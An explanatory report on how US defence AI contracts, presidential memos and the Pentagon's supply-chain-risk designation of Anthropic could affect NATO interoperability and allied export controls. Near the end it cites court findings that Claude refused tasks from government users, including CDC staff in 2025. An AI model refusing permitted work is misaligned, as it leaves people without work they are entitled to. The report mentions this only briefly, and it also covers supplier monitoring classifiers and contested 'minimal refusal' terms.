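# How US defence AI procurement could affect NATO interoperability and allied export controls on frontier models

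## The buyers, the models and the rules that connect them

The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) buys its most advanced artificial intelligence from a handful of American companies. NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European countries, uses products from some of the same companies, as do several of its members' ministries and agencies. A change in the Pentagon's terms can therefore affect people who never signed a contract with it. Allied officials then have to work out whether their systems will keep running and still exchange information with American ones. They may also have to judge whether export law will change in the United States, Europe or elsewhere.

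European allies depend more on the United States for military AI than it depends on them. ICDS (2026), a research institute in Tallinn, describes American dominance in both the military use of AI and the industry that makes it, with uneven adoption among European members. It says Europeans had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would stay within principles the allies had agreed. American policy then began to prioritise speed. ICDS is arguing for a European AI industry and its brief is slanted towards that case, but an ally that doesn't want such an industry still needs to know what it relies on.

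### What a military receives

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, both developed by San Francisco companies. "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise an intelligence report, translate a message and look for flaws in software, without a separate program for each task. New models quickly overtake older ones, so an ally still running last year's version may no longer have a frontier model.

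At its core, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Other parts of the system are much easier to change, such as the standing instructions that accompany every request and the filters that block certain requests or answers. A supplier can tighten a filter in an afternoon, and the system will then refuse requests it answered the day before. Altering a model can mean changing any of these parts, and most such changes need no retraining.

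A military can use a model in three ways. With remote access, it sends requests over a network to machines that the supplier owns or rents. With hosting on a government cloud, a cloud company runs the model in data centres reserved for government work, some of which have no connection to the public internet. The military can also hold the weights, keeping the file on its own machines and running the model itself. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish those of their strongest models.

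| | Who can cut it off | Who can alter it | What the user has left after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The supplier, at once, by closing the account; also any cloud company whose machines the supplier rents | The supplier, by changing the version, the instructions or the filters | Its own data and past answers |
| Government cloud | The cloud company; the supplier too, if the set-up gives it a way in | Usually the supplier prepares a new version and the cloud company or the customer installs it; some set-ups let the supplier update directly | Its data, if it can get them out of the cloud |
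| Holding the weights | The holder; the supplier only if it built a software lock into the product | The holder, who can retrain the model or change its filters | A supplier who walks away leaves a working model that slowly falls behind |

The government cloud is the hardest case to assess from outside, because it depends on technical arrangements that buyers and sellers seldom publish. The Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly allows only cloud deployment. Such a term would keep the model's weights off aircraft, vehicles and other machines in the field. OpenAI had not published the contract when Rosen wrote.

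Contracts can limit these powers without removing them. A no-disable clause, for instance, forbids a supplier to switch off, degrade or materially change a deployed system without government approval. It protects the government that signed it, but not an ally using the same model under another contract. Governments can also restrict suppliers. If Washington lawfully orders an American company to stop serving a foreign customer, the customer can lose remote access the same day. Model weights already on the customer's machines will keep working, even if the order forbids their use.

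In NATO's newest arrangement, OpenAI provides the alliance's core institutions with cybersecurity models through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders doing authorised security work. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, tokens being the fragments of text by which suppliers measure use. Zorz does not say where the models run. Billing by the token is typical of remote access, but a cloud host can meter use in the same way. The token figure therefore does not show what OpenAI could switch off, and an official who wants to know has to ask.

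A military may also acquire a model as part of another company's product. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, gathers data from many military sources and lets staff apply AI to them. NATO's version, MSS NATO, offers applications that include large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and GPT. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) does not identify who makes those language models. Janes reports that NATO has installed the system at its supreme headquarters in Belgium (SHAPE) and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. The software's location does not establish where the language models run or who could withdraw them.

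### Who buys, and who decides

The Pentagon and allied defence ministries each buy for their own forces under their own country's procurement law. CSIS's *Strengthening NATO Starts with Fixing Its Industrial Base* notes that each European state also manages its defence industry nationally. Allied governments get access to AI models in different ways. The British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, according to Rosen. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland have access to OpenAI's Daybreak. NATO does too, but through a separate relationship with OpenAI.

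NATO itself buys a small share of what its members use. *Navigating NATO procurement*, a British government guide for companies hoping to sell to the alliance, states, "There is no central organisation responsible for procurement". The two most relevant agencies here are the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) and the NATO Support and Procurement Agency. The NCIA buys digital systems and handled both Maven and the OpenAI arrangement. The NATO Support and Procurement Agency runs multinational purchases and the upkeep of equipment. NATO's *Strategy for Industry-NATO Cooperation* (2026) explains that members may use either agency to buy on their behalf but are not obliged to.

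NATO's procurement rules cover only common funding, the money that members pay into shared budgets, whether an agency, a military command or a host country spends it. *Procurement Policy for NATO Common Funding* (NATO, 2025) makes open competition among companies from participating nations the norm for larger purchases. Buyers may go straight to one company (sole source) for reasons that include urgency and "interoperability with existing capabilities", but above a financial threshold they need approval from NATO's Budget Committee or Investment Committee.

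That ground for skipping competition favours suppliers whose products are already installed. The Maven purchase predates the 2025 policy but followed the same pattern. The allies agreed to a sole-source contract, and the process took six months. In *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, Rozouvan (2025) cites a SHAPE representative as saying that Maven was already in use across nine NATO nations. A product that several members already run is easier to justify as the common standard, and once it becomes the standard, later purchases have to be compatible with it.

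NATO takes decisions by consensus. It says that all its committees consult until every member can accept the result, without voting. Each country "retains complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions", according to *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, NATO's page on its main political body. NATO therefore cannot tell Berlin to drop a supplier because Washington has dropped it. But the United States, like any member, can withhold its agreement when a committee has to approve a common-funded purchase, so it could hold up a NATO contract without using American procurement law.

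NATO also does not write its members' procurement or export laws, so an American decision would not trigger any NATO rule. The industry strategy that allied leaders endorsed at their summit in Ankara in July 2026 calls industrial policy "a national prerogative" and disclaims any legal effect of its own. The European Union has a common export regulation, but its member states' national authorities issue most of the licences. Britain, Canada, Norway, Turkey and the United States each have their own export laws.

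### What interoperability asks for

NATO can help its members' forces work together. NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) defines the term as the ability of allies to act together "coherently, effectively and efficiently" towards their military objectives. This means that different nations' forces and systems can exchange information and act on it together.

Suppose a Lithuanian radar picks up a drone crossing the border, and the nearest unit able to shoot it down is German. The radar has to send the drone's position in a format the German computers can read, and the position must be accurate and recent enough to aim at. Both forces need the same procedure for deciding who may order the shot, and their operators have to mean the same thing by "hostile". The radar and the launcher can come from different manufacturers, because NATO's definition of interoperability does not require common equipment.

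Two allies can run different frontier models, or one of them can run none, and their forces may still be interoperable if each can read and use what the other sends. An American decision to drop a supplier damages interoperability only where it prevents that exchange. A shared service might shut down, or American staff might stop accepting reports that an ally prepared with the excluded model. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026) gives trust in another nation's data the same weight as the network that carries it. The command, which develops and tests new ways of fighting for the alliance, also warns that adding interoperability to a system afterwards is slower and costs more than designing it in. An ally that has to replace a model in a hurry would be adding it afterwards.

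### What an export control does

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government's permission, usually a licence, before it sends certain items abroad. The reference site Global Sanctions divides the items controlled under European rules into military items, which are designed or adapted for military use, and dual-use items. *Dual-Use Items*, from the Austrian economics ministry (BMWET), defines these as goods, including software and technology, that can serve both civilian and military purposes.

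An American firm normally needs a licence from Washington before it ships controlled military night-vision goggles to the Polish army. Poland then needs American consent before it passes them on to Ukraine. NATO membership alone does not exempt a country from these requirements. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, wants the United States to lift them for certain allies on selected equipment, and notes that Congress has already given Britain and Australia more flexibility.

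Software can count as an export without being physically shipped. Under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, a transfer can qualify even if nobody pays and ownership doesn't change, according to Winston & Strawn's *Pocket Guide to EU Export Control and Regulation*, and a company sending a file to its own foreign branch may be exporting it. Model weights are stored as files, so if a control covers them, copying them from a server in Virginia to one in Belgium is the sort of transfer that needs a licence. Remote access is harder to classify because the weights stay where they are and only prompts and responses cross the border.

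### Three acts that are easy to confuse

A purchasing decision settles what one customer buys and on what terms. When the Pentagon asks for an any-lawful-use clause, it seeks the right to use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own policy says. The clause binds the company that signs it but does not change a Dutch contract for the same model, though the company may later offer the Dutch similar terms.

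A supplier ban goes further, because the Pentagon can use a supply-chain-risk designation to exclude a company from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The ban does not stop the company from selling abroad, but it can affect an ally whose equipment comes from one of those contractors. Rosen expected that NATO partners that had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms might face legal and financial trouble.

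An export control bars a sale abroad or makes it depend on a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the rules for dual-use items and the State Department administers those for military ones. These rules apply whether or not the Pentagon is a customer, so an ally may be unable to buy a model that the Pentagon buys in quantity, or may be free to buy one that it has banned.

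The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. By July, European governments were pressing for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, and Washington was deciding which of them could have it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes American policy as swinging between export controls and wider allied access, while US agencies, including the Defense Department's National Security Agency, tested the model themselves. The US government therefore still saw value in Anthropic's models after the March designation, and allies were not free to obtain them.

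NCIA completed the Maven purchase on 25 March 2025. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. On 22 July, the North Atlantic Council issued NATO's common-funding policy, according to NCIA's *Procurement*. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered that any-lawful-use clauses be added to its AI contracts within 180 days. It notified Anthropic on 4 March 2026 that the company had been designated a supply-chain risk. NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced NATO's access to its cyber models in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

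## How to read an American military AI contract

An allied lawyer will rarely see a complete American military AI contract. The Pentagon has released some heavily redacted documents, OpenAI has published a few passages of its agreement, and presidential and departmental memos set out terms that officials have been ordered to include in contracts. A company has no obligations under these memos until it signs a document containing their terms.

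### The agreements on record

In July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's office for data and AI, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling caps what the government may spend but does not oblige it to spend anything near that sum, so the $200 million figure is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon had bought. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists a potential value of just under $2 million for OpenAI's agreement and almost the same for Anthropic's.

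The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents from these deals that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four agreements provide for data to pass both ways between company and military.

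OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards are other-transaction agreements, which let the Pentagon buy prototypes outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main American rulebook for government contracts. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains that under the Regulation, default clauses and a statutory procedure for disputes supplement the terms the parties wrote, while an other-transaction agreement has only what the parties negotiated, within the limits of federal law. A lawyer reading one therefore can't assume that it includes any of the standard American clauses.

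The developer's own agreement may also lack some of the relevant terms. Claude reached classified American networks through Palantir's Maven as well, and in such a case some of the terms are in a private agreement between Palantir and the developer.

Agreements for classified networks followed in 2026. OpenAI signed one on 27 February, and the Pentagon announced a larger group on 1 May. The Department of War's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some counts give seven because the morning's release named seven companies and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic is missing because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk, a decision still before the courts in October, according to Vincent (2026),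 in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

The eight agreements do not give the Pentagon eight competing frontier models, because the companies do different jobs. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud businesses, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips.

### Permitted use

The first thing to find is the sentence that grants the right to use the model. In a January strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. That deadline passed on 8 July 2026. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

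A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its model. OpenAI and its competitors, for instance, ban the public from using their models to develop weapons of mass destruction. Without a usage policy, the only limit is American law, and the Pentagon initially decides what the law allows.

A law firm's note on LexBlog pointed out that the department had not yet released its standard wording. The department's May announcement used a slightly different phrase, "lawful operational use". In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' documents on classified networks, so outsiders could not tell whether all the signatories had accepted the same clause.

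The fullest public wording comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", with limits. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions where those rules require human approval. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed to add that the department must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed the new wording.

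The added sentence bans domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", so it does not protect a Dutch citizen living in Utrecht. The published passages also require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose for handling private information, but they leave the definition to American directives.

Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even if the government considered a use lawful. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* concludes that OpenAI's contract would permit such surveillance or weapons if they complied with existing law and Pentagon policy, but Anthropic's would not. According to Tillipman, Anthropic also wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits, whereas OpenAI's wording leaves interpretation to the government.

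If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some class of drone, Anthropic's ban would still apply, but the sentence in OpenAI's contract, which depends on that requirement, would no longer cover those drones. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. But the published passages give a date of issue only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump ordered the department to update in June. Without the full agreement, outsiders cannot check how the contract keeps the earlier rules in force.

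Tillipman also objects to the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign network and receive information about Americans as a by-product. If the contract doesn't define domestic surveillance, the government can argue that nobody intended any.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed similar language in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. It would have given the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After companies objected, GSA redrafted it in June to limit use to the purposes and scope of each contract.

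GSA issued the clause, previously a draft, at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause belongs to GSA's regulation and does not set the terms of the Pentagon's own agreements. It is still useful to allied lawyers because its text is public and shows what suppliers will accept.

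### The power to disable or modify

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The no-disable clause stems from Section 2(c), which requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

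The grammar doesn't make clear whether approval can permit a shutdown or only a modification. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the exception to all three actions, so nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval. On that reading, a supplier may still switch a system off if the government agrees.

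Read strictly, the word "capability" in section 2(c) requires more than a supplier's promise never to close the Pentagon's account, because the supplier could still close it. The obvious way to comply is to host the model where the supplier cannot access it. An ally could then find that the supplier can remotely shut off the ally's version of a product but not the American one.

OpenAI's published terms are hard to reconcile with this. The company says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model, and that it can run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers and can flag a forbidden use. If an updated classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, OpenAI has arguably degraded the system. The company published these terms three months before NSPM-11, and they do not settle which side would prevail. Tillipman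 had already raised the conflict in March and read Hegseth's memo as favouring the government.

A disputed document shows how a contract could address refusals directly. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that define "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

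"Minimal refusal rates" can't be cited as an agreed term. But the signed February agreement has a heading for the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", and the government has blacked out the text below it. The heading suggests the parties had in mind models made or adapted for the Pentagon. If so, the Pentagon could get different refusal behaviour without any change to the model that a Danish ministry uses.

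### Updates and behaviour

Hegseth's January memo directs the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. NSPM-11 requires government approval for material modifications. A contract has to reconcile the two requirements, so the lawyer should check who tests a new version, who may refuse it, and how long the old one stays available.

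An ally using the same supplier is not entitled to receive new models on the same timetable. American staff could be using a new model within a month while an allied ministry waits for its own security approval. The systems may still exchange data, but the two staffs could get different answers to the same question.

Under GSA's clause, according to Will, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the American government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness. An ally using the same version of the system would hear about the problem only if its own contract had a similar term or somebody chose to pass on the warning.

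Other terms concern the model itself. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued template language to carry out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that buying offices can adapt the wording to the risk. Those offices must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies, and a reseller may have less of it than the developer.

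GSA softened its own version. It largely dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and now asks for "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The word "train" matters to other customers because a change made in training may end up in the model everyone uses. A separate filter for the American government costs little, but training a separate frontier model is far more expensive.

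The memo's provision on modular systems could help an ally. Hegseth told programme managers to require documented interfaces that let a third party connect or replace components without the main contractor's help. If the contractor sells the same design abroad, a foreign buyer could find it easier to replace one model with another.

### Security and data

The May agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for cloud systems that hold secret and more sensitive information. OpenAI confirms that its agreement is cloud-only. If a model has passed American checks for one of these environments, that does not mean it has passed NATO's or Norway's.

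The security terms also cover people. OpenAI's February agreement provides for company engineers to work inside the military, and Biddle found that they may deploy to combatant commands, which run American operations in each region. At one of these, US European Command in Stuttgart, an allied officer could share a room with a supplier's employee and would want to know what that employee is allowed to see.

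Data terms need careful reading because allied information can enter an American system during a joint operation. Under the GSA clause, "Government Data" generally means whatever goes into or comes out of the model under the contract. If an American analyst enters a Polish report, the supplier would owe its duties to protect that report to the US government. The June redraft also barred suppliers from training models on this data. Before sharing the report, Poland would have to ask whether the Pentagon's agreements have an equivalent.

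Security duties also extend to some subcontractors. GSA's final clause flows down only to those that handle government data, a change that followed comments from Nvidia and others. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms of service.

Its rules on foreign control matter to European developers. The March draft banned foreign AI. Under the June version, contractors were instead to maximise their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules down for a fully open model, meaning one whose developer publishes its design, weights, code and data. Publishing only the weights does not qualify, so a French company could give its weights away and still face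 questions about foreign control when an American contractor wants to use its model.

### Termination

The American government can end an ordinary federal contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. A supplier that disputes an instruction usually has to keep working and claim money later. In other-transaction agreements, the parties write their own exit and dispute terms.

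OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Tillipman doubts that this offers much protection, because by the time a supplier withdraws, the use it objected to has already happened, and the supplier may not be able to withdraw at all. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

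Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including the one against disabling systems. This also applies to work such a company does as a subcontractor. One refusal doesn't seem to amount to a repeated pattern, but the memorandum doesn't define the phrase.

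Agencies may set up a process for waivers of up to one year. Possible grounds include operational need, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The head of the agency must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The section does not provide for renewal. If a weapons maker uses an excluded company's model in a product it also sells abroad, its foreign customers can use the one-year limit to estimate roughly how soon that component might change.

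The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, while the June draft would have allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. If the government terminates for cause, the supplier's bill for decommissioning cannot exceed 25% of the affected order's value.

NSPM-11 is also meant to make any single termination less disruptive. Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. This protects the United States if it loses one supplier, but an ally that relies on one of those vendors doesn't benefit from the Pentagon's alternatives unless it has contracts with them too.

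### What the memorandum offers allies

Section 2(c) also calls for interoperability "across the national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other American agencies with a national security role. An American army system therefore has to work with an American intelligence system, but the section doesn't require either to work with an ally's.

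The memorandum's only instruction on allies is in section 4(e). It directs American intelligence to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing those findings "as appropriate". An allied ministry could receive useful warnings about foreign models, such as Chinese ones, but the section doesn't give it access to American models or notice when the Pentagon changes supplier. An allied government also could not rely on the memorandum in court, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States.

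### Whether contracts should settle this

The White House bases its case on democratic accountability. In the fact sheet, it describes a chain of command that runs from the voters, who elect the president, to the soldier. A supplier that can block a lawful order is outside that chain, and no voter or court-martial can hold it responsible for the result. There is also a practical danger that a hosted model, unlike a rifle, could stop working in the middle of an operation because its maker dislikes the war. The reports that commanders depend on Claude make that worry hard to dismiss.

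Some critics of military AI accept part of this. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private companies were gaining power over decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

Tillipman agrees that suppliers should not govern war and surveillance, but wants Congress and the courts to do it. A statute binds everyone and follows a public debate. The parties to the OpenAI agreement negotiated it in a few days, amended it after a consumer boycott, and announced the new terms on social media. The government interprets the contract's limits, acts on its interpretation, and at worst faces a dispute months later. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails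 on AI* (2026) for paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

The government has a good argument for taking away the supplier's off switch. The same argument is a weaker defence of "any lawful use", because it rests on the assumption that existing law already covers what these models can do. Tillipman concedes that OpenAI's technical controls might stop a forbidden use as it happens, which no court could do, but section 2(c) puts those controls in doubt.

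### A checklist for the allied lawyer

Most of these terms apply only to the American contract. A term affects other customers when the supplier or contractor builds one product for everyone, and only that company can confirm whether it does this. The last column therefore lists what to ask that company about.

| Term | Normal reach | How it could change an ally's product |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | US contract only | The supplier rewrites its general usage policy to match |
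| No disabling without approval | US contract only | The supplier removes remote controls from software that all customers share |
| Latest model within 30 days | US contract only | Hardly at all, since the model is already on public release |
| Notice of harmful changes | US contract only | It doesn't; the ally needs its own notice term |
| Data protection and reporting of violations | US contract and subcontractors that handle its data | A subcontractor adopts the same safeguards for everyone |
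| Termination or suspension | US contract only | A contractor replaces the model in a product it also exports |
| Fewer refusals | US contract only, if the supplier keeps a separate military version | The supplier retrains the common model |
| Documented, replaceable components | The product built for the US | The contractor exports the same design |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Can change the product every customer receives | The supplier meets the term in training, and all customers get the result |

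## How to tell how far a ban on a supplier reaches

To find out how far a ban reaches, an ally should start with the signed document and the statute it cites, rather than public statements about it. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the American military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced an Italian shipyard that repairs US Navy vessels to cancel its office subscription to Claude. The designation he signed on 3 March was much narrower, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco later ruled that he had no legal power to impose the wider ban.

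Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic received a separate letter for each on 4 March and challenged them in different courts. It has since defeated one designation and lost its first challenge to the other, so a contractor needs to know which designation applies to its contract.

### Two statutes and two definitions of risk

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code applies only to the Pentagon. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too. The comparison below follows the accounts in Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

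| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, after consulting procurement officials; Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary | The head of the agency that is buying |
| What risk counts | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
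| What else the official must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| What the official may exclude | The supplier's products, from contracts and subcontracts for systems used in intelligence, command or weapons | The supplier, from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Who gets notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, with a chance to respond beforehand unless the need is urgent |
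| Which court reviews it | A federal trial court, in Anthropic's case the one in San Francisco | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", the term in section 3252. It also adds the verb "manipulate", which, unlike "sabotage", need not imply hostility.

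Neither section lets the Pentagon decide what other departments buy. The 2018 Act also allows broader exclusion orders, but Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) noted in April that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

### From the ultimatum to the appeals court

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

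On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

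Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other departments that relied on it. Hegseth's post followed about an hour later.

The formal determination of 3 March took its reasons from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court file identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Lin, nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to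 that use.

On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. The email is the best evidence that the designation was a bargaining tool, although a department that needs a product might keep negotiating with a supplier it distrusts.

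Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation or the two social media directives. It took effect on 2 April, and the government appealed the same day. On 3 April GSA made Anthropic's models available to civilian agencies again.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. They did not rule on whether the designation was lawful. American civilian agencies could now use Claude, while the Pentagon continued to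 exclude it.

The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). The D.C. Circuit joined the two petitions.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before acting and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under section 4713.

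### Why the courts reached different results

The two courts gave different weight to the same technical fact. In San Francisco the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once it is installed. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, that left only the Pentagon's complaint that it could not trust a company that criticised it.

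Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in Washington, answered the point about back doors by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his opinion at length, including his statement that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that froze its model to keep the supplier out would soon be using an outdated one.

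This is the majority's best argument, but it applies equally to every company that trains its own models. The majority also cited more specific evidence, that Claude had refused tasks from government users "on more than one occasion". But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 are weak evidence of a military risk. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

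The legal argument was about the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, reports that the majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, a supplier can "manipulate" without a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

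Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being designated too.

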